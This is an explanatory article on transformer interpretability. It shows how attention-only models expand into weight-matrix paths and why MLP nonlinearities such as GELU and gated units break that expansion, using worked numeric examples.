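# MLP Nonlinearities and the Limits of Linear Circuit Analysis in Transformers

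## Transformer MLPs and the method of expanding a model into paths

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, using a very large set of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out from the weights what computation such a network performs. Researchers look for circuits, which are small parts of a network, and the weights connecting them, that carry out a recognisable step such as copying a name from earlier in the text.

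A standard transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position separately. Attention layers can be analyzed directly from their weights, mostly by multiplying matrices, and on a very small model this method accounts for the whole computation. The method does not carry over to MLPs, because an MLP applies a nonlinear function between its matrices. It is not obvious how much this limits the analysis, or whether the nonlinearity is the main difficulty with MLPs.

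### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. From then on the model keeps one vector per token position, and every layer adds something to it:

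$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the set of vectors before layer $l$, and $F_l$ is what that layer computes. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

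*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on the fact that the residual stream does no processing and layers only add to it. Each layer multiplies the stream by one matrix to get its input, and uses another matrix to write its output back to the stream. The effect of an early layer's output on a later layer's input is therefore a product of two matrices, however many layers lie between them. The paper calls these products virtual weights.

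This single-stream design is still the norm, and *GHC* (2026) describes it as the backbone of modern large language models while proposing an alternative. Some newer designs run several streams in parallel. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of one such design, states that most interpretability techniques do not transfer directly to these designs.

### Attention heads

An attention layer consists of several heads that work side by side, each adding its own output to the stream. A head computes its output in three steps. It multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each position by a value matrix $W_V$. For each position $i$ it takes a weighted average of the results, with weights $A_{ij}$ that are positive, sum to one, and cover only the current and earlier positions. It then multiplies that average by an output matrix $W_O$. Since the two matrices always occur together, one can merge them into $W_{OV}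 = W_O W_V$ and write

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad h(x) = (A \otimes W_{OV})\,x.$$

The matrix to the left of $\otimes$, the attention pattern $A$, mixes positions, and the matrix to the right transforms the vector at each position in the same way. If a head at position 5 puts 0.9 of its attention on position 2 and 0.1 on position 5, its output at position 5 is $W_{OV}(0.9\,x_2 + 0.1\,x_5)$.

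The attention pattern itself depends on the input. The head computes it as $A = \text{softmax}(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K x)$, where the query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine how strongly each pair of positions matches. The head as a whole is therefore not linear, and doubling its input does not simply double its output. But if a researcher runs the model once, records every $A$, and runs it again with those patterns held fixed, each head in the second run only applies a matrix to its input. Elhage and colleagues call this freezing the attention patterns. It makes the logits of an attention-only model a linear function of the tokens.

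*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) made the same split earlier that year for a different purpose. It proved that the output of a stack of attention layers is a sum over paths through the heads. Each path contributes a position-mixing matrix that depends on the input and a product of weight matrices that does not. The 2021 framework paper credits Dong et al. with this structure and uses it to interpret weights.

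### Expanding the product

Path expansion rewrites a model as a sum of terms, each a product of the weight matrices along one path from input to output. In the simplest case, a model with no layers embeds a token and then unembeds it, so its logits are $W_U W_E$ applied to the current token. Such a model can only learn bigram statistics, or which tokens tend to follow a given token.

Now add one attention layer. The model is a product of three factors (embed, attend, unembed), and the middle factor is itself a sum, because the residual stream carries the original embedding past the heads:

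$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big).$$

The first term, the direct path, moves no information between positions because $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix, so it can only affect bigram statistics. Elhage and colleagues found that it often represents word pairs that no general grammatical rule predicts, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

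Each remaining term belongs to one head and contains a matrix, $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. This matrix is the head's OV (output-value) circuit. Each entry gives the change in one output token's score when the head attends to one source token, that is, gives its position a large weight. A second matrix of the same size, $W_E^\top W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h W_E$, is the head's QK (query-key) circuit, which gives the matching score between any two tokens. From the two matrices, a researcher can read off skip-trigrams, which are rules that raise the probability of token C when the current token is B and token A occurred earlier.

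Reading the tables this way shows errors as well as skills. One head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Separate matrices determine where the head attends and what it predicts, so it cannot pair "in" only with "mind" and "at" only with "bay". The tables also show a lot of copying, in which a token raises the probability that it will appear again. A summary statistic based on eigenvalues suggests that 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying, though this is strong evidence rather than proof.

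An OV table for a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to keep in mind. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression. Each step of the algorithm is now understood, and the remaining problem is how to summarize it.

That problem also goes away when the vocabulary is small enough. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained models with eight tokens, six of them names, on a simplified version of a standard test in which the model must predict "Mary" after "John, Mary, John". A one-layer model with a single head split its probability about evenly between the two names, while one with two heads got every case right. At the final position, the first head's output lies mostly along the sum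 of the two names' embeddings, and the second head's lies mostly along the correct name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name roughly cancels when the residual stream adds them. The second head's output also has some component along the sum, so the two roles are not fully separate. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the model generalises. Still, attention solves this nontrivial task without any MLP, in a model whose tables are all eight by eight.

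With two layers, the product has two middle factors, and the expansion gains terms that pass through a head in each layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out the smallest case, with one head per layer and the attention patterns omitted. It has four terms: the direct path, a path through each head alone, and a path through both. The path through both acts like a single head with pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$, and is called a virtual attention head. With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, there are $(1+H)^L$ paths, so two layers of 12 heads already give 169.

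Most of the paths in such an expansion may not matter much. Elhage and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model by fixing its attention patterns to their recorded values and removing all paths above a given length. Virtual heads, which are paths through more than one attention head, contributed little, though they expected these to matter more in larger models.

First-layer heads in that model affected second-layer heads mainly by changing where those heads attended. The frozen expansion hides this effect inside $A$. Recovering it requires expanding the attention scores as well, which works because a score, before softmax, is a product of two linear functions of the stream. This second expansion explains induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. A first-layer head copies to each position information about the token before it. The induction head in the second layer then attends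 to positions whose preceding token matches the current one, and predicts that the token there will come next.

This treatment works around two nonlinear steps, softmax and layer normalization. Layer normalization takes each vector entering a layer, subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Only the division is nonlinear, and it scales the whole vector by a single number. One can therefore fold the other operations into the neighbouring matrices and treat that number as a weight on the paths that pass through.

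### The MLP layer

An MLP layer acts on the vector at each position separately. In its standard form, leaving out constant terms, it is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x),$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the vector to a longer one, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry by itself, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to the width of the stream. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, used a stream of width 512 and an inner layer of width 2,048. Its $\sigma$ was the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

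Many later models, including those the 2021 framework had in view, use the GELU instead. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived it from a random version of the same switch. Multiply a number $z$ by one with probability $\Phi(z)$ and by zero otherwise, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below $z$. The average outcome is

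$$\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z).$$

For large positive $z$ this is almost $z$, and for large negative $z$ it is almost zero. In between it bends: GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(−1) about −0.16. A linear function would have to give 0 for the sum of those two, since the inputs cancel. The GELU gives 0.68. (Many recent models use gated units, which multiply two readings of the input together.)

Each entry of the inner vector belongs to one neuron. Neuron $i$ has fixed input weights, row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$, and a fixed output vector, column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. It computes its pre-activation $z_i$ from the residual stream, then applies $\sigma$ to get its activation $\sigma(z_i)$. The layer's output is the sum of all the neurons' output vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation.

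Ferrando and colleagues point out that an MLP's neurons, the coordinates of its inner layer, are more likely to be individually meaningful because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. In a purely linear network, one could apply any rotation to the inner vector and undo it in the next matrix without changing the output, so no individual coordinate would be special. The nonlinearity breaks this symmetry in the inner layer, but the residual stream has no such preferred coordinates.

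Many neurons are nevertheless polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether some subtle feature shared by cats and cars might explain this and found none. Such neurons make circuits hard to read, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is in effect 25 connections that share one weight.

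### The decision to leave MLPs out

The 2021 framework deals almost entirely with models that have no MLP layers. These models still work, and they avoid a collapse that affects attention layers on their own. Dong and colleagues proved that without MLPs or a residual stream, attention layers make the vectors at all positions converge towards the same vector extremely fast as depth grows. They found that the residual stream, which attention-only models keep, does most to prevent this, while MLPs slow it down.

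Elhage and colleagues called leaving out MLPs "a major weakness" and noted that MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They did so partly because attention heads raised problems that earlier circuit work on image models had not faced, and which were easier to treat in isolation. They had also had much less success with MLPs. They wrote that because of the GELU "we can't linearize through MLP layers as we did attention layers". Instead, they proposed the approach used for image models, which is to find out what each neuron represents, how the network computes it, and what later layers do with it.

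*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* treats MLPs as open to analysis despite their nonlinearity. The nonlinearity forces the analysis to go through neurons, but the researchers thought the mathematics was fairly clean, provided one could find neurons worth reasoning about. They mostly could not find such neurons. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In a note added in February 2023, co-author Chris Olah again named MLPs as the paper's biggest weakness. The researchers had suspected that the difficulty came from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many of them.

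There is now less reason for that pessimism about neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to break activations into more interpretable parts. MLPs as a whole are still arguably among the least understood parts of the transformer, according to *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025).

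Path expansion is still used on models with MLPs, with each MLP kept as a single unexpanded term. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) treats a two-block model this way. The first attention layer receives one input, the first MLP two, the second attention layer three, the second MLP four and the final output five, for a total of 15 connections. Researchers can then study which of these connections matter, but the expansion does not break down the computation inside either MLP.

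## Why path expansion stops at an MLP layer

Multiplying out an attention-only model works because every layer acts on a sum term by term, once a researcher fixes the attention patterns. If the embedding and a head have both written to the residual stream, the next layer's response to the two together is its response to the embedding plus its response to the head. An MLP layer does not have this property. The argument has three steps:

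1. Path expansion replaces $F(a+b)$ with $F(a)+F(b)$ at every layer $F$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors that earlier components wrote to the residual stream.
2. An MLP applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each pre-activation, and $\sigma(a+b)$ generally differs from $\sigma(a)+\sigma(b)$.
3. An MLP's output therefore does not split into one part for each component that wrote its input.

It helps to see what would happen without $\sigma$. The layer's two matrices would then collapse into one, $M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$, plus a constant, as *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) sets out. Writing $A$ for an attention layer with its patterns fixed, attention followed by this linear MLP gives

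$$(I+M)(I+A)x = x + Ax + Mx + MAx.$$

*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) uses this expansion for transformer blocks that it has first made linear. The four terms are a path that bypasses both layers, one through attention only, one through the MLP only, and one through both. With $\sigma$ back in place, the algebra gets only as far as

$$x + Ax + \text{MLP}(x + Ax).$$

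The last term mixes two routes, and no rearrangement separates them. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counts the terms in a deeper network. A stack of $L$ linear blocks expands into $2^L$ paths, while a stack of $L$ nonlinear blocks gives a sum of only $L+1$ terms, one for the embedding and one for each block. Block outputs can be added whether or not the blocks are linear, but splitting a block's output into a separate term for each part of its input requires linearity.

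The path theorem of Dong and colleagues also covers attention layers with a residual stream but not MLPs. When they add MLPs, they wrap each layer's sum of heads in an unspecified function and use only its Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the function can magnify the difference between two inputs. This constant is enough to bound how fast the vectors at different positions converge, but not to determine what the MLP computes.

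Step 3 holds in general, though not for every set of weights. Two neurons with opposite input weights and opposite output vectors together contribute $\text{GELU}(z) - \text{GELU}(-z)$ along one direction. This equals $z$ exactly, so the pair is linear. Training doesn't have to produce such pairs. A trained MLP layer could still be close to linear on the inputs it usually receives, but this would have to be measured.

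### Dividing one neuron's output

A single GELU neuron is enough to show the problem. Suppose two components write to the residual stream. The neuron's input weights turn each contribution into a number, and the two numbers add up to the neuron's pre-activation.

| First reading | Second reading | GELU of each, added | GELU of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.683 | 1.954 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.683 | 0 |
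| 3 | −1 | 2.837 | 1.954 |

In the first row, the two components together produce 0.27 more than the sum of their separate outputs. In the second, they cancel, so the neuron outputs zero.

The third row shows why researchers cannot simply agree on a way to divide the difference. By itself, the second component would produce GELU(−1), or about −0.16. Removing it from the full input instead raises the neuron's activation from 1.954 to 2.996, so its contribution appears to be −1.04. Both measurements are sensible, and they would be identical for a linear layer, but here they differ by a factor of more than six.

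ReLU is non-additive in fewer cases. It is exactly additive when both inputs are positive, so ReLU(1) + ReLU(1) and ReLU(1 + 1) both equal 2. Additivity fails when the inputs have opposite signs. For example, ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, but ReLU(1 + (−1)) is 0.

This failure is also what makes the layer useful. A single attention head could not promote both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without mixing them up. A neuron after the attention layer can take both words into account. Let it read 1 from "in" at the current position and 1 from "keep" through a head, and add a constant of −1 to its pre-activation. With both words present its activation is GELU(1), about 0.84, and with only one it is GELU(0), which is zero. If its output vector promotes "mind", the model gets the pairing right. It would make little sense to credit part of that 0.84 to "keep" and part to "in", since neither has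 any effect without the other. (With neither word present, the activation is about −0.16, a small push the other way.)

Chen and colleagues recover separate paths with Taylor expansions, which are polynomials that match a function's value and some of its derivatives at a chosen point. They expand the layer once around each component of its input and take a weighted average. For the first row of the table, the version without slopes averages GELU(1) with GELU(1) and gives 0.841, less than half the true value. Including the slopes raises the result to 1.925. But each slope term multiplies one component's reading by the slope at the other's, so it can be attributed only to the pair. Whatever the polynomials miss goes into a remainder, which need not vanish as their order rises. In some of their experiments on language models, the remainder was small and the expansion's logits pointed in nearly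 the same direction as the model's own.

### What still multiplies out

The nonlinearity affects one step of the MLP, and everything on either side of that step remains linear. Elhage and colleagues work this out for a model with one attention layer followed by one MLP. The pre-activations have the same expansion as the logits of an attention-only model, with the neurons' input weights in place of the unembedding:

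$$z = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_{\text{in}}W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_{\text{in}}W_{OV}^hW_E\big).$$

The first matrix has a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and each entry gives how strongly that token, at the current position, excites or inhibits that neuron. Each head has a similar matrix, which gives a token's effect on each neuron when the head attends to it. A neuron therefore has one set of weights for each head, which Elhage and colleagues compare to a neuron in an image model having one set for each relative position in the image.

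On the output side, the matrix $W_U W_{\text{out}}$ gives the effect of each neuron's activation on each logit. This holds for the last MLP in a transformer of any depth, because the only later steps are a normalization, which rescales the whole vector, and the unembedding.

In the one-layer model, these tables and the attention circuits together describe the whole computation. To predict what a neuron does, a researcher looks up the relevant entries, adds them, applies the known activation function to the total, and multiplies the result by a fixed list of logit changes. With 12 heads, 3,072 neurons and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 13 input tables and one output table, each with about 154 million entries. All 14 together have fewer entries than the OV table of one head. However, the researcher cannot multiply an input table by an output table to get a single table from tokens to logits,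 because the activation function comes between them.

The same pattern repeats in deeper models. A neuron's activation scales a fixed output vector, so its direct effect on the pre-activation of any later neuron is that activation times a constant weight. Path expansion therefore restarts after each neuron and continues to the next. Elhage and colleagues note that the analysis gets harder with depth because it must account for how one MLP affects another downstream.

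### Attention is nonlinear too

This account may seem unfair to MLPs. Softmax is nonlinear as well, and path expansion copes with it only by recording the attention patterns and holding them fixed. One can do the same with an MLP. Let $w_{\text{in},i}$ be the input weights of neuron $i$ and $w_{\text{out},i}$ its output vector. Then, apart from constants,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\; w_{\text{out},i}\,w_{\text{in},i}^\top\, x, \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{\sigma(z_i)}{z_i}.$$

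Each $w_{\text{out},i}\,w_{\text{in},i}^\top$ is a fixed rank-one matrix that reads from one direction of the residual stream and writes to one direction. The multiplier $g_i$ depends on the input. For a ReLU it is 1 or 0, and for a GELU it is $\Phi(z_i)$, a number between 0 and 1. An attention layer has the same form, $\sum_h A^h(x) \otimes W_{OV}^h$, with the attention pattern as the multiplier.

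So a researcher can run the model once, record every multiplier, and hold them all fixed. The MLP is then a linear map that reproduces its output exactly on that input, and path expansion can continue through it. This map generally differs from the Jacobian, the matrix of the layer's first derivatives. In the third row of the table, the multiplier is $\Phi(2)$, about 0.977, and the neuron's output of 1.954 divides into about 2.93 from the first component and −0.98 from the second.

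*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) makes the resemblance exact by proving that a neuron can be rewritten as an attention head with an internal width of one. The proof uses the SiLU, a close relative of the GELU that multiplies $z$ by $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The head attends only to its own position and to one extra, constant token. It scores its own position 0 and the extra token $-z$, so softmax puts a weight of exactly $1/(1+e^{-z})$ on its own position. The value there is $z$ times the neuron's output vector, and the extra token's value is zero, so the weighted average is the neuron's output. A rescaled SiLU never differs from the GELU by more than about 0.02, so the construction also works approximately for models that use the GELU.

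Taken literally, the 2021 framework's remark that we cannot linearize through MLPs "as we did attention layers" is too strong, because fixing a neuron's multiplier makes the neuron linear in its input, just as fixing the attention pattern makes a head linear.

However, fixing the neurons' multipliers explains less than fixing attention patterns. An attention pattern is informative on its own because it shows which earlier words a head used. A head also uses separate weights to compute its pattern and the content it moves, so a researcher can study the two separately. In Huben and Morris's construction, the query and value weights are the same vector, so the neuron's multiplier is computed from the same number it multiplies.

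Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, objects that the rewriting is circular, because finding the multiplier requires passing the input through the nonlinearity that the multiplier was supposed to explain. Sharkey writes, "This framing doesn't simplify anything at all!" For a single neuron that overstates the problem, since the multiplier is a known function of $z_i$, and $z_i$ expands into readable terms. The objection is stronger for the whole layer. Each component's effect on the output depends on thousands of multipliers, and each of those depends on everything else in the residual stream. If a component contributes 1 to $z_i$, the multiplier scales that contribution to 0.98 when another component adds 1, to 0.84 when nothing else is present, and to 0.5 when another component cancels it. The frozen expansion is therefore correct for one input and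 has to be recomputed for the next.

### How many paths there are

The other difference is that a layer has many more neurons than heads. The number of paths through $L$ layers of $H$ heads is $(1+H)^L$, and the same formula works for neurons with fixed multipliers if $H$ is replaced by the number of neurons per layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that circuit researchers often study, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons.

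| Units a path may pass through | Choices per layer | Paths through 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Heads only | 13 | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| Neurons only | 3,073 | 7.1 × 10⁴¹ |
| Heads and neurons | 39,949 | 1.7 × 10⁵⁵ |

Part of this gap comes from the choice of units. Each head in this model has an internal width of 64. Cutting it into 64 rank-one pieces, each comparable to a neuron, would give 768 pieces per layer and about 4 × 10³⁴ paths, shrinking the advantage of attention from a factor of 10²⁸ to one of 10⁷. But there is a good reason to keep heads whole: one attention pattern governs all 64 dimensions, while each neuron has its own multiplier. A researcher who understands the pattern therefore understands something about the whole head.

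Huben and Morris make a similar comparison for GPT-3, a much larger model with 96 heads and 49,152 neurons in each layer. Its MLPs have twice as many parameters as its attention layers, but converting them to attention heads produces about 500 times as many heads as the attention layers have. They suggest that scale is the main obstacle to applying attention methods to MLPs.

An analysis doesn't need to cover every path counted in these totals. Attention-only models already have far too many paths to inspect one at a time, but researchers can still analyze them because a few short paths account for most of the output. Many neurons also have multipliers near zero on a given input, which makes every path through them negligible. There are still too many paths to list and check in order, so any neuron-level analysis needs a way to find the important ones without examining the rest.

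### The algebraic and the representational obstacle

MLP layers pose two distinct obstacles. The algebraic obstacle is that no fixed matrix gives an MLP's output for every input. The representational obstacle is that the units left to study, the neurons, are very numerous and may be hard to interpret.

The algebraic obstacle and the difficulty of interpretation can occur separately. Even if each neuron in a one-layer model responded to one recognisable thing, the nonlinearity would prevent researchers from writing down a table from tokens to logits, but they could still trace the computation from the input tables to the neurons and from the neurons to the logits. An attention-only model with fixed patterns presents no algebraic obstacle, yet each of its OV tables has billions of entries. Sharkey makes explicit that this kind of work assumes researchers can interpret a linear map, however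 large, because otherwise they could not interpret even a big linear regression.

Later papers tend to give an algebraic reason for stopping at the MLP layer. Sharkey writes that the 2021 framework excluded MLPs because they could not be linearised. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) likewise says that MLPs have been treated as irreducible because of their activation function, and *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives a similar history. All three advocate bilinear layers, which remove the algebraic obstacle because they have no elementwise activation function.

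Elhage and colleagues instead emphasized that neurons are "particularly tricky to understand" and enormous in number. They thought that working through neurons would otherwise be tractable. They had expected neurons to be easier to understand because a layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and information can bypass them, so there seemed to be less pressure on any one neuron to represent several features. According to Olah's 2023 note, they had suspected that the difficulty came from superposition, which is an explanation based on how the model represents features.

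A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that if a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature. The post also warns against treating superposition and polysemanticity as synonyms, because the first is only one explanation for the second.

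*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied the effect in small ReLU networks trained on artificial data. For example, three features can be represented in a plane as arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. When only the first is present, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference, and a ReLU sets them to zero, so the readings are correct. When the first two features are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the ReLU leaves both features at half strength. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few occur at once. The paper reports that sparse features do allow more compression than a linear model could achieve, but with interference that requires nonlinear filtering.

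At least in these toy models, the activation function causes both obstacles. It prevents the algebraic expansion, and it makes packing features together worthwhile for a network. The obstacles still need different remedies, because a layer with an activation function that is easier to expand might not have units a person can interpret, and finding interpretable units would still leave the layer nonlinear.

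The representational obstacle arguably matters more for tracing circuits. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) object that the strength of any connection from an earlier feature to an MLP's output varies across inputs. In the formula with multipliers, this strength is a sum over all the neurons, and each term changes with its multiplier. They therefore replace the MLP with a transcoder, a wider and sparsely active layer that imitates it. The transcoder also contains a ReLU, which they accept because its units are interpretable and the weight from an earlier feature into any one unit is constant. The weight into an ordinary MLP neuron is also constant, but on their account the neuron lacks a clear meaning, so a connection that ends there explains little.

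Researchers now disagree about how polysemantic real neurons are. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Neither result reduces the number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest model in the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the necessary number rose about twentyfold.

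## How GELU and gated linear units combine their inputs

How far an MLP departs from a linear map depends on the function its neurons apply. Earlier models such as GPT-2 used the GELU, but most current ones use gated linear units (GLUs), in which each neuron multiplies two projections of the residual stream, one of them passed through an activation function. This makes the path algebra harder because the product is a second nonlinearity on top of the activation function. But when a gated neuron is strongly active, its output is close to a difference of two squares, which gives it two well-defined input directions.

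### ReLU, GELU and SiLU as multipliers

The ReLU multiplies its pre-activation $z$ by either 0 or 1. The GELU instead multiplies $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, and the SiLU (also known as Swish) multiplies it by $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both of these multipliers rise gradually from 0 to 1 as $z$ increases.

| $z$ | GELU multiplier | SiLU multiplier | ReLU($z$) | GELU($z$) | SiLU($z$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
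| −2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 4 | 4.00 | 3.93 |

The ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so its only nonlinearity is the kink at zero. The GELU instead curves gradually between roughly −2 and 2, and the SiLU does so over about twice that range. Outside those ranges, both stay close to the ReLU. Both dip below zero for negative inputs, the GELU to −0.17 and the SiLU to −0.28.

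The GELU and SiLU are nearly linear close to zero, unlike the ReLU, which has a corner at zero however small the range of inputs. For small $z$, the GELU is about $z/2 + 0.40z^2$ and the SiLU is about $z/2 + 0.25z^2$. If $z$ stays within 0.1 of zero, the squared term is at most 8% of the linear term for the GELU and 5% for the SiLU, so the neuron outputs about half its input.

### Gated linear units

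Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the transformer's MLP with a layer that has two input matrices:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron has a gate reading $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and a linear reading $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$, and its activation is

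$$a = \sigma(g)\,u.$$

Here $g$ is a reading of the input, not a multiplier. The layer is called a SwiGLU when $\sigma$ is the SiLU, a GeGLU when it is the GELU, and a ReGLU when it is the ReLU. The design extends a 2016 layer by Dauphin and colleagues that passed $g$ through a sigmoid.

Shazeer trained the same 12-layer encoder-decoder model with each kind of layer to fill in missing stretches of text. Gated layers have three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut their width from 3,072 neurons to 2,048 to keep parameter counts equal. The scores below are log-perplexities, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, so lower is better.

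| Layer | Activation | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU | $\text{SiLU}(z)$ | 1.683 |
| GELU | $\text{GELU}(z)$ | 1.679 |
| ReLU | $\text{ReLU}(z)$ | 1.677 |
| Original GLU | $\text{sigmoid}(g)\,u$ | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | $g\,u$ | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | $\text{ReLU}(g)\,u$ | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | $\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$ | 1.636 |
| GeGLU | $\text{GELU}(g)\,u$ | 1.633 |

Every gated layer did better than every ungated one. GeGLU's improvement of 0.044 over ReLU means the correct token typically got about 4.5% more probability. The bilinear layer, which has no activation function, achieved two thirds of that improvement, so much of the benefit seems to come from the product. Shazeer did not explain why the gated layers did better.

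Gated units are now standard. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists SwiGLU as part of the established transformer design and uses it in models from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses it in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an unconventional version with a residual connection. Of the open models that *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines, the Llama and Qwen models use SwiGLU and the Gemma models use GeGLU.

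A partial exception is *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an NVIDIA model whose MLP neurons square the output of a ReLU. Since $\text{ReLU}(z)^2 = \text{ReLU}(z)\cdot z$, a squared-ReLU neuron is a ReGLU neuron whose two readings are the same. Having two different readings appears to help, though. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU at equal parameter counts and found that SwiGLU had lower training loss, by a margin that grew to about 1% at 30 billion parameters, but ran up to 5% slower.

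### The product as a second nonlinearity

Fixing the multiplier makes an ungated neuron linear, but not a gated one. If $m$ is the multiplier that $\sigma$ applies to $g$, then $a = m\,g\,u$, so with $m$ fixed the activation is still a product of two readings, $g$ and $u$. This product is itself nonlinear, and it remains when $\sigma$ is removed to make the layer bilinear.

Suppose that two components $A$ and $B$ have written to the residual stream, so that $g = g_A + g_B$ and $u = u_A + u_B$. Then

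$$g\,u = g_A u_A + g_B u_B + g_A u_B + g_B u_A.$$

The first two terms each belong to one component. The last two belong to the pair, and a researcher can divide them between the two components only by convention, such as giving half to each. The number of shared terms grows quickly with the number of components. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, each reading has 13 parts, one for each head and one for the direct path from the embedding. The product of the two readings has 169 terms per neuron, and 156 of them involve two different components.

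The readings still expand as before, so a researcher can tabulate how each token affects $g$ and $u$. A gated layer needs twice as many of these input tables per neuron as a GELU layer, but each table is no harder to compute.

Such a product is useful for detecting phrases like "keep … in mind". A gated neuron can detect "in" with its gate and use its linear reading to detect "keep", which an attention head delivers. If each reading is 1 when its word is present and 0 otherwise, the activation is $\text{SiLU}(1) \times 1$, or about 0.73, when both words are present and exactly zero if either is missing. The gated neuron doesn't need the negative constant that a GELU neuron does.

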